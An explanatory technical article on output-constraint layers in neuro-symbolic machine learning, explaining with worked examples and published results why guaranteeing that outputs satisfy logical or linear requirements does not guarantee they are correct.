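# What output-constraint guarantees leave unverified in learned systems

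## What does an output-constraint layer guarantee, and how?

An output-constraint layer is a final stage of a neural network that makes every output satisfy a set of written requirements. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Training usually yields outputs that are right most of the time on inputs resembling the examples, but it guarantees nothing about any single output. A network that scores well on average can still produce impossible combinations, such as a traffic light showing red and green at once. To exclude such outputs, engineers can keep the learned part, called the base network, and attach a layer that changes its outputs into ones the requirements permit. Most of this work belongs to neuro-symbolic learning, a branch of machine learning that combines networks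 with explicit rules. Its standard examples come from driving and medicine, where one impossible output can do harm.

### Requirements, admissible outputs and correct ones

The traffic-light rule, written ¬red ∨ ¬green ("not red or not green") in logical notation, comes from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). The dataset has 22 driving videos in which every marked object carries some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "crossing" and "red traffic light", and 243 requirements about which labels can go together. A network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the labels that score above a chosen threshold make up the output. An output that satisfies all the requirements is admissible. Of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels, only 4,985,868 are admissible, about one in 440,000. Six leading video networks of the time, trained in the ordinary way, gave inadmissible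 outputs more than 90% of the time at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows that one of the six labelled a traffic light red and, one frame later, labelled the same light both red and green. Suppose the light was red. The output "red" is consistent, meaning that it satisfies the stated requirements, and correct, meaning that it matches the true answer. "Red and green" is neither. Under this one rule, "green" is consistent but incorrect, and so is an output with no colour. If the requirements are true, every output that violates them is incorrect, so a layer that excludes those outputs excludes a real class of errors, but the outputs it allows can still be incorrect.

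Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification (its full set of design requirements), from validation, which shows that the specification captures what people need. An output-constraint layer is a form of verification. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, offer it as an alternative to the usual ways of certifying a finished network. Verification software tries to prove that no input leads to a violation, but it is hard to apply to large networks. Testing works on large networks but cannot rule out violations on untested inputs. A layer that enforces the requirements by construction avoids both problems.

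The layer does not validate the requirements it enforces. If the traffic-light rule were replaced with the false rule "every traffic light is green", the layer would enforce that too, with the same proof. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) prove in *CASPER* that their layer works for any finite set of requirements that some output can satisfy, whether or not the requirements are true. The driving requirements therefore had to be validated separately. The team wrote a first set by hand, removed the redundant ones and kept only those that every human-made label in the dataset obeyed. This last filter removed at least one sensible rule, that nothing can move towards the camera car and away from it at the same time, because some faulty human labels broke it. The team adds that its 243 requirements may not be complete from every point of view. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues want developers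 to revise requirements throughout the building of a model, as software engineers already do.

### The guarantee and its first consequence

Write f_θ for the complete model, base network and layer together, where θ stands for the weights. Write K(x, y) for the statement that output y satisfies the requirements on input x. The guarantee is then:

*For every θ and every x: if some y satisfies K(x, y), then f_θ(x) satisfies K(x, f_θ(x)).*

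*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) defines it in nearly these terms. The if-clause covers inputs for which the requirements contradict one another, so no output could comply. A requirement may depend on the input ("if an object is in front of the vehicle, the output must be *stop*") or apply to every input, like the rule about red and green.

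The guarantee carries no information about what the network has learned, because the proof holds for every θ, regardless of how the weights were obtained. It applies equally to a network with random weights that has seen no examples and to a base network that ignores its input and always produces the same output. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives a related example of a model that must keep its output below 1 and can comply by always returning the same small constant. Its plots of a model at the first stage of training show the constraint already satisfied while the learned curve is still far from the true one.

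Konathala and colleagues tested whether a network trained with a constraint layer learns to meet the requirements without it. The network receives an image of terrain from the video game Warcraft II, divided into a grid, and has to mark the minimum-weight path from one corner to the opposite one. The path must be connected, stay on the grid and reach the goal. With the layer in place, every output met these requirements, on both 12 by 12 and 30 by 30 grids. When the researchers trained a network with the layer and removed it before testing, 60.5% of outputs met them on the small grid, compared with 62.5% for a network that had never had the layer. On the large grid, the figures were 9.4% and 6.4%. Training with the layer had therefore taught the network almost nothing about the requirements. Adding the layer to a network trained without it brought the figure to 100%.

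Other methods give a guarantee that holds only for particular weights. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, use a logic solver to choose the weights of the network's last layer so that the requirement holds for every input within set bounds. When ordinary training next adjusts the earlier layers, the guarantee no longer holds until the solver runs again. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, finish training with a search for compliant weights, and can guarantee compliance only if the search succeeds before its iteration limit. They leave the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to later work, and this caveat applies to all these theorems because they concern exact numbers. Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, proposes building logic into the structure of the whole network. The trainable versions of *and*, *or* and *not*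 in this design match their truth tables only in the limit, as one setting grows without bound, and the weights must obey their own constraints throughout training.

### Zeroing and renormalising probabilities

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, works on the probability of each complete output, meaning each whole set of labels. It multiplies that probability by 1 if the output is admissible and by 0 if it is not, then divides by the total that remains, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

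p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the base network's distribution over outputs, c is 1 if an output meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q · c over all outputs.

If a base network gives "red" a probability of 0.625 and "green" a probability of 0.8, and the two are treated as independent, its most probable output is "red" and "green" together, which is impossible.

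| Output | Base network | After zeroing | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and green | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| red only | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| green only | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
| neither | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

The layer now returns "green only". That output is still 2.4 times as probable as "red only", as it was before the correction, because dividing by a common total doesn't change the ratios between admissible outputs. If the light was red, the layer has not corrected the base network's error of ranking green above red.

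With 41 labels, the same table would have 2.2 trillion rows. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing them by encoding both the distribution and the requirements as circuits, which are graphs of sums and products with enough structure to compute the total Z in time proportional to the circuit's size. The method accepts any requirement in propositional logic (any combination of labels with *and*, *or* and *not*), and requirements may also include discrete inputs, such as which roads exist on a map. Because the method is so general, the circuits can become very large. In Konathala and colleagues' pathfinding tests, the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example on both grid sizes. The formula also works only if at least one admissible output has non-zero probability, because otherwise it would divide by a Z of zero.

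### Checking and reordering class scores

Many classifiers score every class and choose the one with the highest score. Leino and colleagues write each requirement for such a model as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the order of the scores. Their self-correcting layer checks which input conditions hold and collects the corresponding ordering conditions. If the base network's scores already meet them, the layer returns the scores unchanged.

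If they do not, the layer splits the gathered conditions into alternatives, each a list of requirements that one class score above another. It represents each alternative as a graph, with an arrow from the higher class to the lower. A loop in the graph means a contradiction, since some class would have to score above itself. The layer picks an alternative without a loop, first trying those that let the base network's top class stay on top. It then sorts the classes into an order that follows the arrows and reassigns the original score values in that order.

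Suppose classes 0 to 4 have scores of 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and a requirement forbids class 0 from having the lowest score. The layer can comply by ranking class 0 above class 2. It then returns 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which are the same five scores in a different order, and class 1 still has the highest.

Sometimes every alternative contains a loop. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one rule puts class 1 above class 0 for inputs up to 0.5, and another puts class 0 above class 1 for inputs from 0.5 upwards. At exactly 0.5, no output satisfies both rules, so the layer abstains, returning a special symbol instead of scores. Their definition permits abstention only on such inputs. Without that restriction, a layer could meet any specification by always abstaining.

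The requirements can combine order comparisons freely with *and* and *or*, and can attach them to any input condition that a procedure can decide. They cannot compare a score with a fixed number, so this mechanism cannot express the rule about red and green, which concerns two labels each crossing a threshold. An ordering condition can also leave most of the decision open. In an example that Leino and colleagues head "Safety need not imply accuracy", one requirement for an aircraft collision-avoidance network excludes a single advisory from first place in certain situations but does not specify which of the other four should be first.

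The correction takes less than a millisecond in the reported tests. Its running time depends on the requirements and the number of classes but not on the size of the base network, which makes it practical for large models. Network size has no effect because the layer does not check how the base network computed its scores, which also limits the guarantee.

### Raising a parent label to the level of its children

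Hierarchical labels permit a much simpler layer. In a system for annotating medical images, anything labelled "stomach" should also be labelled "gastrointestinal system". *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) sets the final score of every class to the maximum of its own raw score and the raw scores of all its subclasses. If the base network gives "stomach" 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" 0.1, both end up at 0.3. A parent can then never score below its child, which is enough to prove that, for any threshold, the parent passes whenever the child does.

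The layer complicates training. Suppose the image shows the gastrointestinal system but no stomach. The final score of 0.3 for "gastrointestinal system" comes from its child, "stomach", so an ordinary training objective applied after the layer can improve the parent's score only by raising the score for "stomach", which is absent. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the objective so that an absent child's score doesn't count toward its parent's. Training then lowers the score for "stomach" and raises the score for "gastrointestinal system". *GHiML* (2026), a study of seabed images, still describes the method as the predominant framework for hierarchical labels.

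It can express only subclass rules. The 2021 successor by the same two authors accepts rules with several conditions, some of them negative. For example, if an image shows the abdomen but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen. The conclusion of such a rule always adds a label. The traffic-light rule requires a label to be absent, so it can't be written in this form, and neither can most of the driving requirements, 214 of which consist entirely of negated labels.

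A later layer called CCN+ accepts any propositional rule. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), the user orders the labels, and the layer rewrites each rule so that its conclusion concerns whichever of its labels comes last in that order. It then adjusts the labels one at a time. If red comes before green, the traffic-light rule becomes "if red, then not green", and the layer adjusts green to satisfy it. If the order is reversed, the layer adjusts red instead.

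Konathala and colleagues extend this one-at-a-time scheme to variables with more than two possible values. At each step, their layer picks the value that the base network scores highest among those the earlier choices still permit. Before any input arrives, a one-time preparatory stage finds early choices that would leave a later variable with no permitted value and adds rules against them. The computation this stage requires can grow exponentially with the number of variables that the requirements link. Even so, the layer finished on the large pathfinding grids, where CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer both timed out.

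### Projecting numbers onto an allowed region

When outputs are quantities, such as steering commands or estimates of risk, a requirement marks out a region of permitted values, and the layer moves any output that falls outside to a point on the region's boundary. For a single linear requirement, a · y ≤ b, there is an exact formula:

corrected output = y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖²

If y already complies, the maximum is zero and the formula leaves y unchanged. Both a and b may depend on the input. In Min and Azizan's example, the first of two outputs must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the raw output (3, 5) violates this constraint, and the formula moves it to (4, 4).

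Their layer, HardNet, extends the formula to several linear requirements at once. It moves each quantity that violates its limit exactly to that limit and leaves the others unchanged. This works only if some output satisfies all the requirements together and the requirements are linearly independent, which implies that they cannot outnumber the outputs (an upper and a lower limit on one quantity count as one). For example, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues consider models that predict a patient's risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten, where the risk over a longer period can never be lower. That makes nine requirements on ten outputs, which HardNet can enforce. Requiring also that the first risk be at least 0 and the last at most 1 brings the total to eleven, which is too many for the formula.

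This mechanism can only approximate the traffic-light rule. With a threshold of 0.5, a designer could require the two scores to sum to at most 1, so that they could never both pass. Raw scores of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green would become 0.6 and 0.4. But raw scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would also change, to 0.8 and 0.2, even though they already satisfied the traffic-light rule. The rule permits an L-shaped region (red low or green low), but linear inequalities that must all hold at once cannot describe a region with such a notch.

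Other methods handle requirements joined by "or". *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) builds a separate output transformation for each alternative. If a number must be at least 2 or at most −2, one branch always produces values of at least 2, another always produces values of at most −2, and the model learns which branch to use. These requirements cannot change with the input. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) removes that restriction. Its layer enforces if-then rules that apply only to some inputs and that combine linear inequalities using *and*, *or* and *not*. It has to consider every combination of alternatives across the rules in force, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rules. Another version needs less computation but uses a looser approximation of the permitted region. Research continues on faster layers for plain linear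 requirements that vary with the input, and *T-SKM-Net* (2025) is one example.

### What a training penalty does instead

The older and still common way to teach a network about requirements is to add a penalty to the training objective:

objective = prediction error + λ · (amount of violation on the training examples)

The number λ sets how heavily violations count. The approach works for almost any requirement whose violation has a measurable size, and it adds no computation once the network is in use. However, it only penalizes violations during training. Because the objective is a sum, training can accept some violation in exchange for a lower prediction error, as Hoernle and colleagues point out. A larger λ shifts the balance toward meeting the requirement, though Pal and Li note that finding a good value can take a lot of computation. Goyal and colleagues identify a deeper problem,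 which is that even a network that ends training with no violations has been shown to meet the requirement only on the training examples, and may still violate it on other inputs.

In two experiments by Min and Azizan, a penalty greatly reduced the largest violation in one and slightly increased it in the other, while HardNet had no violations in either. In the first, a controller steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. The penalty cut the largest violation from 157.6, for a plain network, to 6.9, which still broke the safety requirement. In the second, networks learned a curve that had to avoid certain regions between −2 and 2, from 50 points that all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. On test points from the whole interval, the largest violation was 3.70 with the penalty and 3.16 without it.

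A designer can also use both a penalty and output correction. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues trained versions of their six driving networks with each method alone and with the two together. Only the versions with corrected output had a guarantee, and the best-performing version used both methods.

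## How often is an output that meets every requirement still wrong?

How often an output that meets every requirement is still wrong depends on how many outputs the requirements allow and how well the base network selects among them. The number of allowed outputs is known exactly for ROAD-R, the driving dataset with the traffic-light rule.

### What the requirements leave open

An output gives a yes or no for each of 41 labels, so specifying one takes 41 bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The requirements exclude 99.9998% of all outputs, but 4,985,868 admissible label sets remain, and choosing among them takes about 22.25 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4,985,868). The requirements therefore provide 41 − 22.25 = 18.75 bits, less than half of the total, and the network must supply the rest correctly.

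This calculation treats all admissible sets as equally likely. Real traffic is more predictable (cars are more common than emergency vehicles), so 22.25 bits is an upper limit on the information the network needs from the image.

The same 18.75 bits turn up in a well-known training penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from the probability that an output is admissible if one draws each label independently, using the network's own probability for it. Up to a constant factor, their penalty is

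semantic loss = −log₂ P(output is admissible)

If a network gives every label a probability of one half, all 2⁴¹ label sets are equally likely, and the semantic loss for the driving requirements is exactly 18.75. Training can reduce this loss to zero by putting all the probability on admissible outputs, even if those outputs are wrong. Xu and colleagues write that the loss measures closeness to the constraint "regardless of which output is correct". The semantic loss becomes the ordinary loss for a labelled example only when a requirement fixes the value of every label, because such a requirement specifies the answer.

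A guarantee that a model's outputs always meet the requirements ensures a correct answer for a given input only when the true answer is the only admissible output, meaning the only one that meets the requirements. If another output is also admissible, the model could return that one every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Sudoku, where one output is admissible

A proper Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so any completed board that keeps the clues and obeys the rules is correct. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports results for AKOrN, a neural Sudoku solver with no rule checker, on puzzles that mostly had fewer clues than its training puzzles. Its accuracy was 89.5% and its violation rate was about 10.5%. These add up to 100% because no board can meet every requirement and still be wrong. A driving network's error rate can't be calculated from its violation rate in this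 way.

But the solution is unique only for the clues as the system reads them. Kong and colleagues describe NeurASP, in which a network reads clues from pictures of digits and a logic solver fills in the board. NeurASP satisfies the constraints 100% of the time, "given perceived inputs". If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the solver works on a different puzzle, and any solution it finds will obey every rule and still be wrong.

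Konathala and colleagues tested a pipeline of this kind on 500 Sudoku boards with handwritten clues. Their layer enforces the no-repeat rule separately in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, because preparing it for the whole board would take too much computation. With this layer, the neural solver got 66.0% of boards entirely right, while the strongest comparison method got 25.2%. The figure rose to 84.7% when another network blanked out doubtful cells and a conventional solver completed the board. Roughly one board in seven still didn't match the true solution, even though the clues allow only one.

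### Driving labels: no violations and nearly the same accuracy

Removing the violations from the six driving networks' outputs barely raised accuracy, which suggests that violations were not the main problem.

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues measure accuracy by frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is calculated from boxes in single video frames. For each label, the evaluation ranks all the boxes that the network has drawn around objects by their score for that label. At each point down the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that carry the label, and recall is the share of real instances found so far. Averaging precision over the levels of recall gives the label's average precision, and averaging over labels gives the final score. A box counts as a match only if it overlaps a human-drawn box enough, which in the main results means that the shared area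 is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

The best ordinary network scored 30.78, and at least 92% of its outputs violated a requirement. With both a training penalty and corrected outputs, the same network had no violations and scored 31.81. Most of this 1.03-point gain came from the penalty, which alone raised the score to 31.78, although the penalties never significantly reduced the number of violating outputs. Correcting the outputs, the step that guaranteed no violations, added only 0.03 points. Under a stricter overlap rule of three quarters, the scores were 15.98 for the ordinary network, 17.26 with the penalty and 17.27 with both.

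Average precision may understate the benefit of the correction. It depends on how boxes rank, and the correction moves a label's score only just past the threshold, which may barely change the ranking. Average precision also falls when the network misses an object or locates it badly, and no rule about labels can fix those errors, so a score of 31.81 does not mean that 31.81% of label sets were right.

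Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues built 36 versions with corrected outputs. All had zero violations, but their scores ranged from 27.41 to 31.81. The six uncorrected networks scored within that range, from 27.57 to 30.78. The guarantee was identical for all 36 corrected versions, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

The number of violations in uncorrected models is also a poor guide to accuracy. The most accurate of the six networks committed more violations per output than the least accurate. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues found a similar mismatch in models that predict diabetes risk over different periods. The predicted risk should never fall as the period gets longer, but neural networks broke this rule at least once for over 99% of patients, and random forests (which average many decision trees) did so for about 20%. Random forests had the fewest violations of the four methods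 and also the lowest accuracy at five years.

### Paths, rankings and hierarchies in 2022

A more direct measure is exact match, the share of outputs in which every label is right. In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues reported both exact match and consistency for their semantic probabilistic layer, which assigns zero probability to inadmissible outputs. They used three tasks in which an ordinary network often produces such outputs.

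In the simple-path task, the network receives a four-by-four grid with a third of its connections removed and has to mark the shortest route between two points. The requirement is only that the marked connections form a route between them, so the network has to learn to find the shortest one. In the ranking task, the network sees how a person ranks six kinds of sushi and predicts how the same person ranks four others. The prediction is required to be a proper ranking. The third task is an earlier version of the Warcraft pathfinding problem, on a 12 by 12 grid. The output is again required only to be a path, not the path with the lowest total weight.

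The table compares the layer with an ordinary network and with the more accurate of the training penalties tested, which was the semantic loss for Warcraft and a variant of it for the other two tasks. The last column divides exact matches by consistent outputs to give the share of consistent outputs that exactly match the true answer. This works because every true answer satisfies the requirements, so every exact match is also a consistent output.

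| Task | Method | Consistent | Exact match | Consistent outputs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft path | Ordinary network | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97% |
| | With penalty | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97% |
| | With layer | 100% | 78.2% | 78% |
| Simple path | Ordinary network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 80% |
| | With penalty | 91.6% | 30.1% | 33% |
| | With layer | 100% | 37.6% | 38% |
| Sushi ranking | Ordinary network | 2.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
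| | With penalty | 96.0% | 18.2% | 19% |
| | With layer | 100% | 20.8% | 21% |

The layer had the most exact matches on every task, so enforcing the requirements improved accuracy. Even so, 21.8% of its Warcraft paths, 62.4% of its simple paths and 79.2% of its rankings met every requirement but were not exact matches.

The ranking task shows how much of such a gain can come from the rules alone. Four items have 24 possible orders, so a program that ignored its input and returned a random order would always be consistent and would be right about 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary network. The layer's 20.8% is far better than chance, so the network had learned something about taste. It probably could not have come near 100%, since six preferences are unlikely to determine four others.

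The last column of the table matters to anyone who treats an invalid output as a warning sign. When an ordinary network produced a valid Warcraft path, the path was the right one 97% of the time. A network that marks connections separately rarely produces a valid path by accident, so validity was good evidence that it had solved the problem. With the layer, every path is valid whether or not the network has solved the problem, so validity is no longer evidence that the path is right. Training penalties can also weaken this evidence, though to a lesser degree, as the simple-path results show.

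Ahmed and colleagues also tested twelve datasets with hierarchical labels, such as gene functions, medical images and microalgae. An output with no labels, or with every label, satisfies every subclass rule. They compared their layer with an earlier one that raises a parent's score to the level of its children. Both layers always produced consistent outputs, so they could differ only in accuracy. On the microalgae data, the newer layer predicted the exact set of correct labels 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the older one. The newer layer's exact-match rate ranged from 1.9% to 86.1% across all twelve datasets and never exceeded 8% on the eight gene datasets.

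These figures are low partly because exact match is a strict measure. In the gene dataset with 1.9% exact matches, 98.2% of individual labels were right. But the second figure overstates how well the model did, because most classes are absent from any one example and a model can score well by predicting that they are absent.

### Are the wrong paths nearly as good?

Ahmed and colleagues reported that the 21.8% of Warcraft paths that did not match were still valid and had costs very close to the minimum, even when they took quite different routes. For a delivery robot that needs a low-cost path rather than one particular path, counting them all as errors is unfair. The 2022 paper supported the claim about costs with examples rather than a distribution of costs.

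Konathala and colleagues reported that distribution for their own layer in November 2026. They tested the layer on 1,000 maps at each of two grid sizes and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Share of outputs | 12 by 12 grid | 30 by 30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid path | 100% | 100% |
| Cost within 10% of the cheapest | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| Cost within 5% | 88.1% | 30.4% |
| Cost within 1% | 81.3% | 18.0% |
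| As cheap as the cheapest | 78.7% | 12.1% |
| Exactly the labelled path | 73.9% | 7.8% |

The reply holds up well on the small grid, where nearly five percentage points of the apparent error come from paths with the same total weight as the labelled one, and fewer than one path in ten exceeds the minimum weight by more than 10%. It fails on the large grid, where every path is valid but about six in ten exceed the minimum by more than 10%.

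The number of valid paths helps explain the difference. The small grid has 705,432 paths that move only right or down (19 bits), and the large one has about 30 quadrillion (55 bits). Both totals are higher when paths can also turn back. The output must be a path on both grids, but this requirement leaves the network with a much harder choice on the large one.

The 2026 figures do not directly update the 2022 ones, because the semantic probabilistic layer timed out in the 2026 tests and the two teams encoded valid paths differently. The 2026 layer's exact-match rate on the small grid is lower than the 78.2% from 2022.

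Konathala and colleagues also added their layer to a network trained without it, which allows a rough estimate of how often repaired outputs are right. On the small grid, the network alone produced valid paths 62.5% of the time and exact matches 58.5% of the time. Adding the layer raised exact matches to 73.6%. If the layer left already valid paths unchanged, about 94% of those were right, compared with 40% of the repaired ones. On the large grid, the same estimate gives 80% for already valid paths and 2.5% for repaired ones. An engineer could therefore recover some of the warning lost through repair by recording whether the base network's output was valid before the layer changed it.

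Some other systems enforce the missing condition by having the network estimate only the cost of each tile, then using a standard algorithm to find the cheapest path. The result is always the cheapest path for the estimated costs, so, as with Sudoku, the remaining errors come from reading the image. Konathala and colleagues leave these systems out of their comparison because the network doesn't predict the path itself.

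### Sums that add up to the wrong total

In another test by Konathala and colleagues, a network reads a row of handwritten digits and reports the digits and their total. The reported digits must add up to the reported total. A network that misreads 3 and 5 as 8 and 5 and reports a total of 13 meets this requirement.

| Number of digits | Individual digits right | Consistent | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
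| 16 | 99.0% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 64 | 98.8% | 100% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 98.5% | 100% | 10.3% |

The share of correct totals falls sharply as the row gets longer, because there are more digits to misread. Consistency stays perfect, and the digit reader's accuracy hardly drops. If errors were independent, a reader with 98.5% accuracy would get all 256 digits right only about 2% of the time. The total is right more often than that because some errors cancel out.

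Without the layer, a separate part of the network guessed the total, and even for 16 digits it was right only 4.3% of the time. A simpler way to get the same consistency is to read the digits and add them up. CTSketch, one of the comparison methods, does this when it makes predictions, and it was almost as accurate as the constraint layer. In the main set of runs, CTSketch got 51.7% of 64-digit totals right and the layer got 52.9%. For 1,024 digits, the figures were 2.3% and 2.4%.

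## Can enforcing a requirement turn a right answer into a wrong one?

Enforcing a requirement can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the requirement is true. When an output is only partly right and violates a requirement, the layer has to change something, and it may change the part that was right. A completely right output is safe if all the requirements are true, because it satisfies them and the layers described so far leave such outputs unchanged. If a requirement is false, the layer may change a completely right output too.

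### A cat that becomes a dog

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their semantic probabilistic layer with the rules that "cat" implies "animal" and "dog" implies "animal". Suppose a picture shows a cat, and a trained base network divides its probability among four outputs.

| Output | Base network | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| cat with animal | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| cat without animal | 0.55 | 0 |
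| dog with animal | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| dog without animal | 0.20 | 0 |

Before enforcement, "cat" has the highest total probability, 0.60. The layer removes the two outputs without "animal" and divides the others by their combined probability, 0.25, which raises "dog" to 0.80. Both rules are true, but enforcing them changes the network's correct species prediction to a wrong one.

As in the traffic-light example, renormalising leaves the odds between admissible outputs unchanged, so "dog with animal" stays four times as probable as "cat with animal". Nearly all of the probability of "cat" came from an output that the rules exclude. A label loses probability when the share of its probability on admissible outputs is lower than the overall share. Here that share is 8% for "cat", 50% for "dog" and 25% overall.

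The probability of the complete true output, "cat with animal", nevertheless rises from 0.05 to 0.20. True requirements can never lower this probability, because the layer divides it by a number no greater than 1. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same result for language models, explicitly assuming that the true answer satisfies the constraint. A test that counted only exact matches would show no loss here, because the base network's most probable output, "cat without animal", was also wrong as a whole. But a user who only wanted to know the species would be worse off.

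The reversal can happen only if the base network links "animal" more closely to "dog" than to "cat". A network that treated the labels as independent would give "animal" the same probability with either one, so these two rules could not change the order of cat and dog. Ahmed and colleagues designed their layer to capture dependencies between labels, so it can represent the numbers in the table.

### One error becomes two

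The layer for hierarchical labels can add errors in a different way. Suppose a picture shows a sofa, the base network scores "dog" at 0.7 and "animal" at 0.2, and a label needs more than 0.5 to pass. The base network gets only "dog" wrong. The layer then raises "animal" to 0.7 to match "dog", which makes both labels wrong. In a deeper hierarchy, one false label can raise the score of every class above it.

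Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also describe the opposite repair, which lowers the child's score to the parent's. On the sofa picture, this gives both labels 0.2, so both are right. If the picture did show a dog, lowering would wrongly remove "dog" and leave "animal" missing, while raising would get both labels right. The requirement rules out "dog" without "animal" but doesn't determine which label is wrong.

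van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, examines this problem using the rule "all ravens are black". If a network reports a raven that isn't black, the object might be a black raven, something else that isn't black, or something else that is black. It might also be a real exception, since white ravens exist. Van Krieken considers the second possibility the most likely, because there are far more non-black things that aren't ravens than there are ravens.

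Van Krieken's experiments show how much the choice of repair can matter. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images, adding penalties for breaking true rules. One rule was that if two images show the same digit and one is a zero, so is the other. Without the rules, accuracy was 95.2%. He compared several mathematical versions of "if-then", which divide the correction differently between the condition and the conclusion. A version that mostly weakened the condition raised accuracy to 96.3%. Another could only strengthen the conclusion, and just 5% of that strengthening, measured by size, was in the right direction. Accuracy fell to 90.5%. These were training penalties rather than output-constraint layers, but the experiment shows that true rules can lower accuracy when a method corrects the wrong prediction.

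### Training with the layer in place

Training through the layer can correct the odds that the layer would otherwise preserve. For the cat picture, Ahmed and colleagues' method trains on the renormalised probability of the true output, which is 0.20. That probability depends only on the odds between admissible outputs, so training has to raise "cat with animal" relative to "dog with animal". Ordinary training could make progress by moving 0.10 from "cat without animal" to "cat with animal", but the layer would still return "dog", because before renormalising "dog with animal" would have 0.20 and "cat with animal" 0.15.

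This works only if the hierarchical layer is trained with the changed objective described earlier. Suppose a class is absent but its n parent classes are all present, and its score is higher than all of theirs. Under the ordinary objective, training lowers that score only if it is above n/(n+1), which is 0.5 for one parent class and 0.91 for ten. Under Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's objective, training always lowers it.

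They compared three methods on eight gene-function datasets, using the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.225 when children's scores were lowered after training, 0.237 when the model was trained with the layer and the ordinary objective, and 0.241 when it was trained with the layer and the changed objective. Part of the gain from 0.225 to 0.237 may come from the direction of the repair, since the layer raises parents' scores instead of lowering children's.

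Evidence from other layers is mixed on whether training with the layer helps. *Pinet* (2025) gives a simple example in which a network performs worse when its constraints are added only after training than when it is trained with them. In Min and Azizan's curve-fitting test, HardNet, trained with its layer, had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one with a penalty. But Leino and colleagues found no clear advantage when they tried a straightforward way of training through their self-correcting layer. On the small pathfinding grid, Konathala and colleagues' layer was about as accurate when added after training as when used during it. One possible obstacle, described in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), is that true background knowledge can reshape the training objective in ways that make the right model harder to learn, even though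 it rules out some wrong models.

### When projection brings an output closer to the truth

Min and Azizan prove that moving a numerical output to the nearest point of a permitted region never takes it further from the truth, provided that the region is convex and contains the truth. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

The proof considers a triangle formed by the raw output r, the corrected output c and the truth t. The angle at c must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from c towards t would stay inside the region and come closer to r, so c could not be the nearest point. The side opposite this angle, from r to t, is therefore the longest. The same geometry gives a more precise bound:

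‖c − t‖² ≤ ‖r − t‖² − ‖r − c‖²

The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance moved.

This result applies to the output as a whole, and a single number can still get worse. In an earlier example, the first output had to be at least as large as the second, and the layer moved (3, 5) to (4, 4). If the truth is (3, 2), this correction reduces the output's distance from the truth from 3 to about 2.24, but the first number, which was exactly right, is now off by 1.

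The result can fail when the region isn't convex, as with the traffic-light rule. Suppose the light is green and the base network scores red at 0.8 and green at 0.7, again with a threshold of 0.5. The smallest change that satisfies the rule lowers green to 0.5, so only red exceeds the threshold. The base network was wrong only about red, but the corrected output is wrong about both colors. The distance from the true scores (0 for red, 1 for green) rises from 0.85 to 0.94.

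HardNet's fast formula for several linear requirements doesn't always find the nearest point either. Min and Azizan prove that it multiplies the error by at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where A is the matrix of the requirements' coefficients and A⁺ is its pseudoinverse. This limit is never below 3. For example, suppose two outputs u and v must satisfy v ≤ 0 and u ≤ 3v, the correct output is (0, 0) and the raw output is (0, 1). The nearest point that satisfies both requirements is the correct output. HardNet instead keeps u − 3v at its original value of −3, because that requirement was already satisfied, and returns (−3, 0), which triples the error.

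### Keeping the top class

Leino and colleagues prove a property called transparency for classifiers that choose one class. The self-correcting layer keeps the base network's top class whenever the requirements permit at least one output with that class on top. So if the requirements always permit the true class to be on top, every input that the base network classifies correctly stays correct, and accuracy cannot fall.

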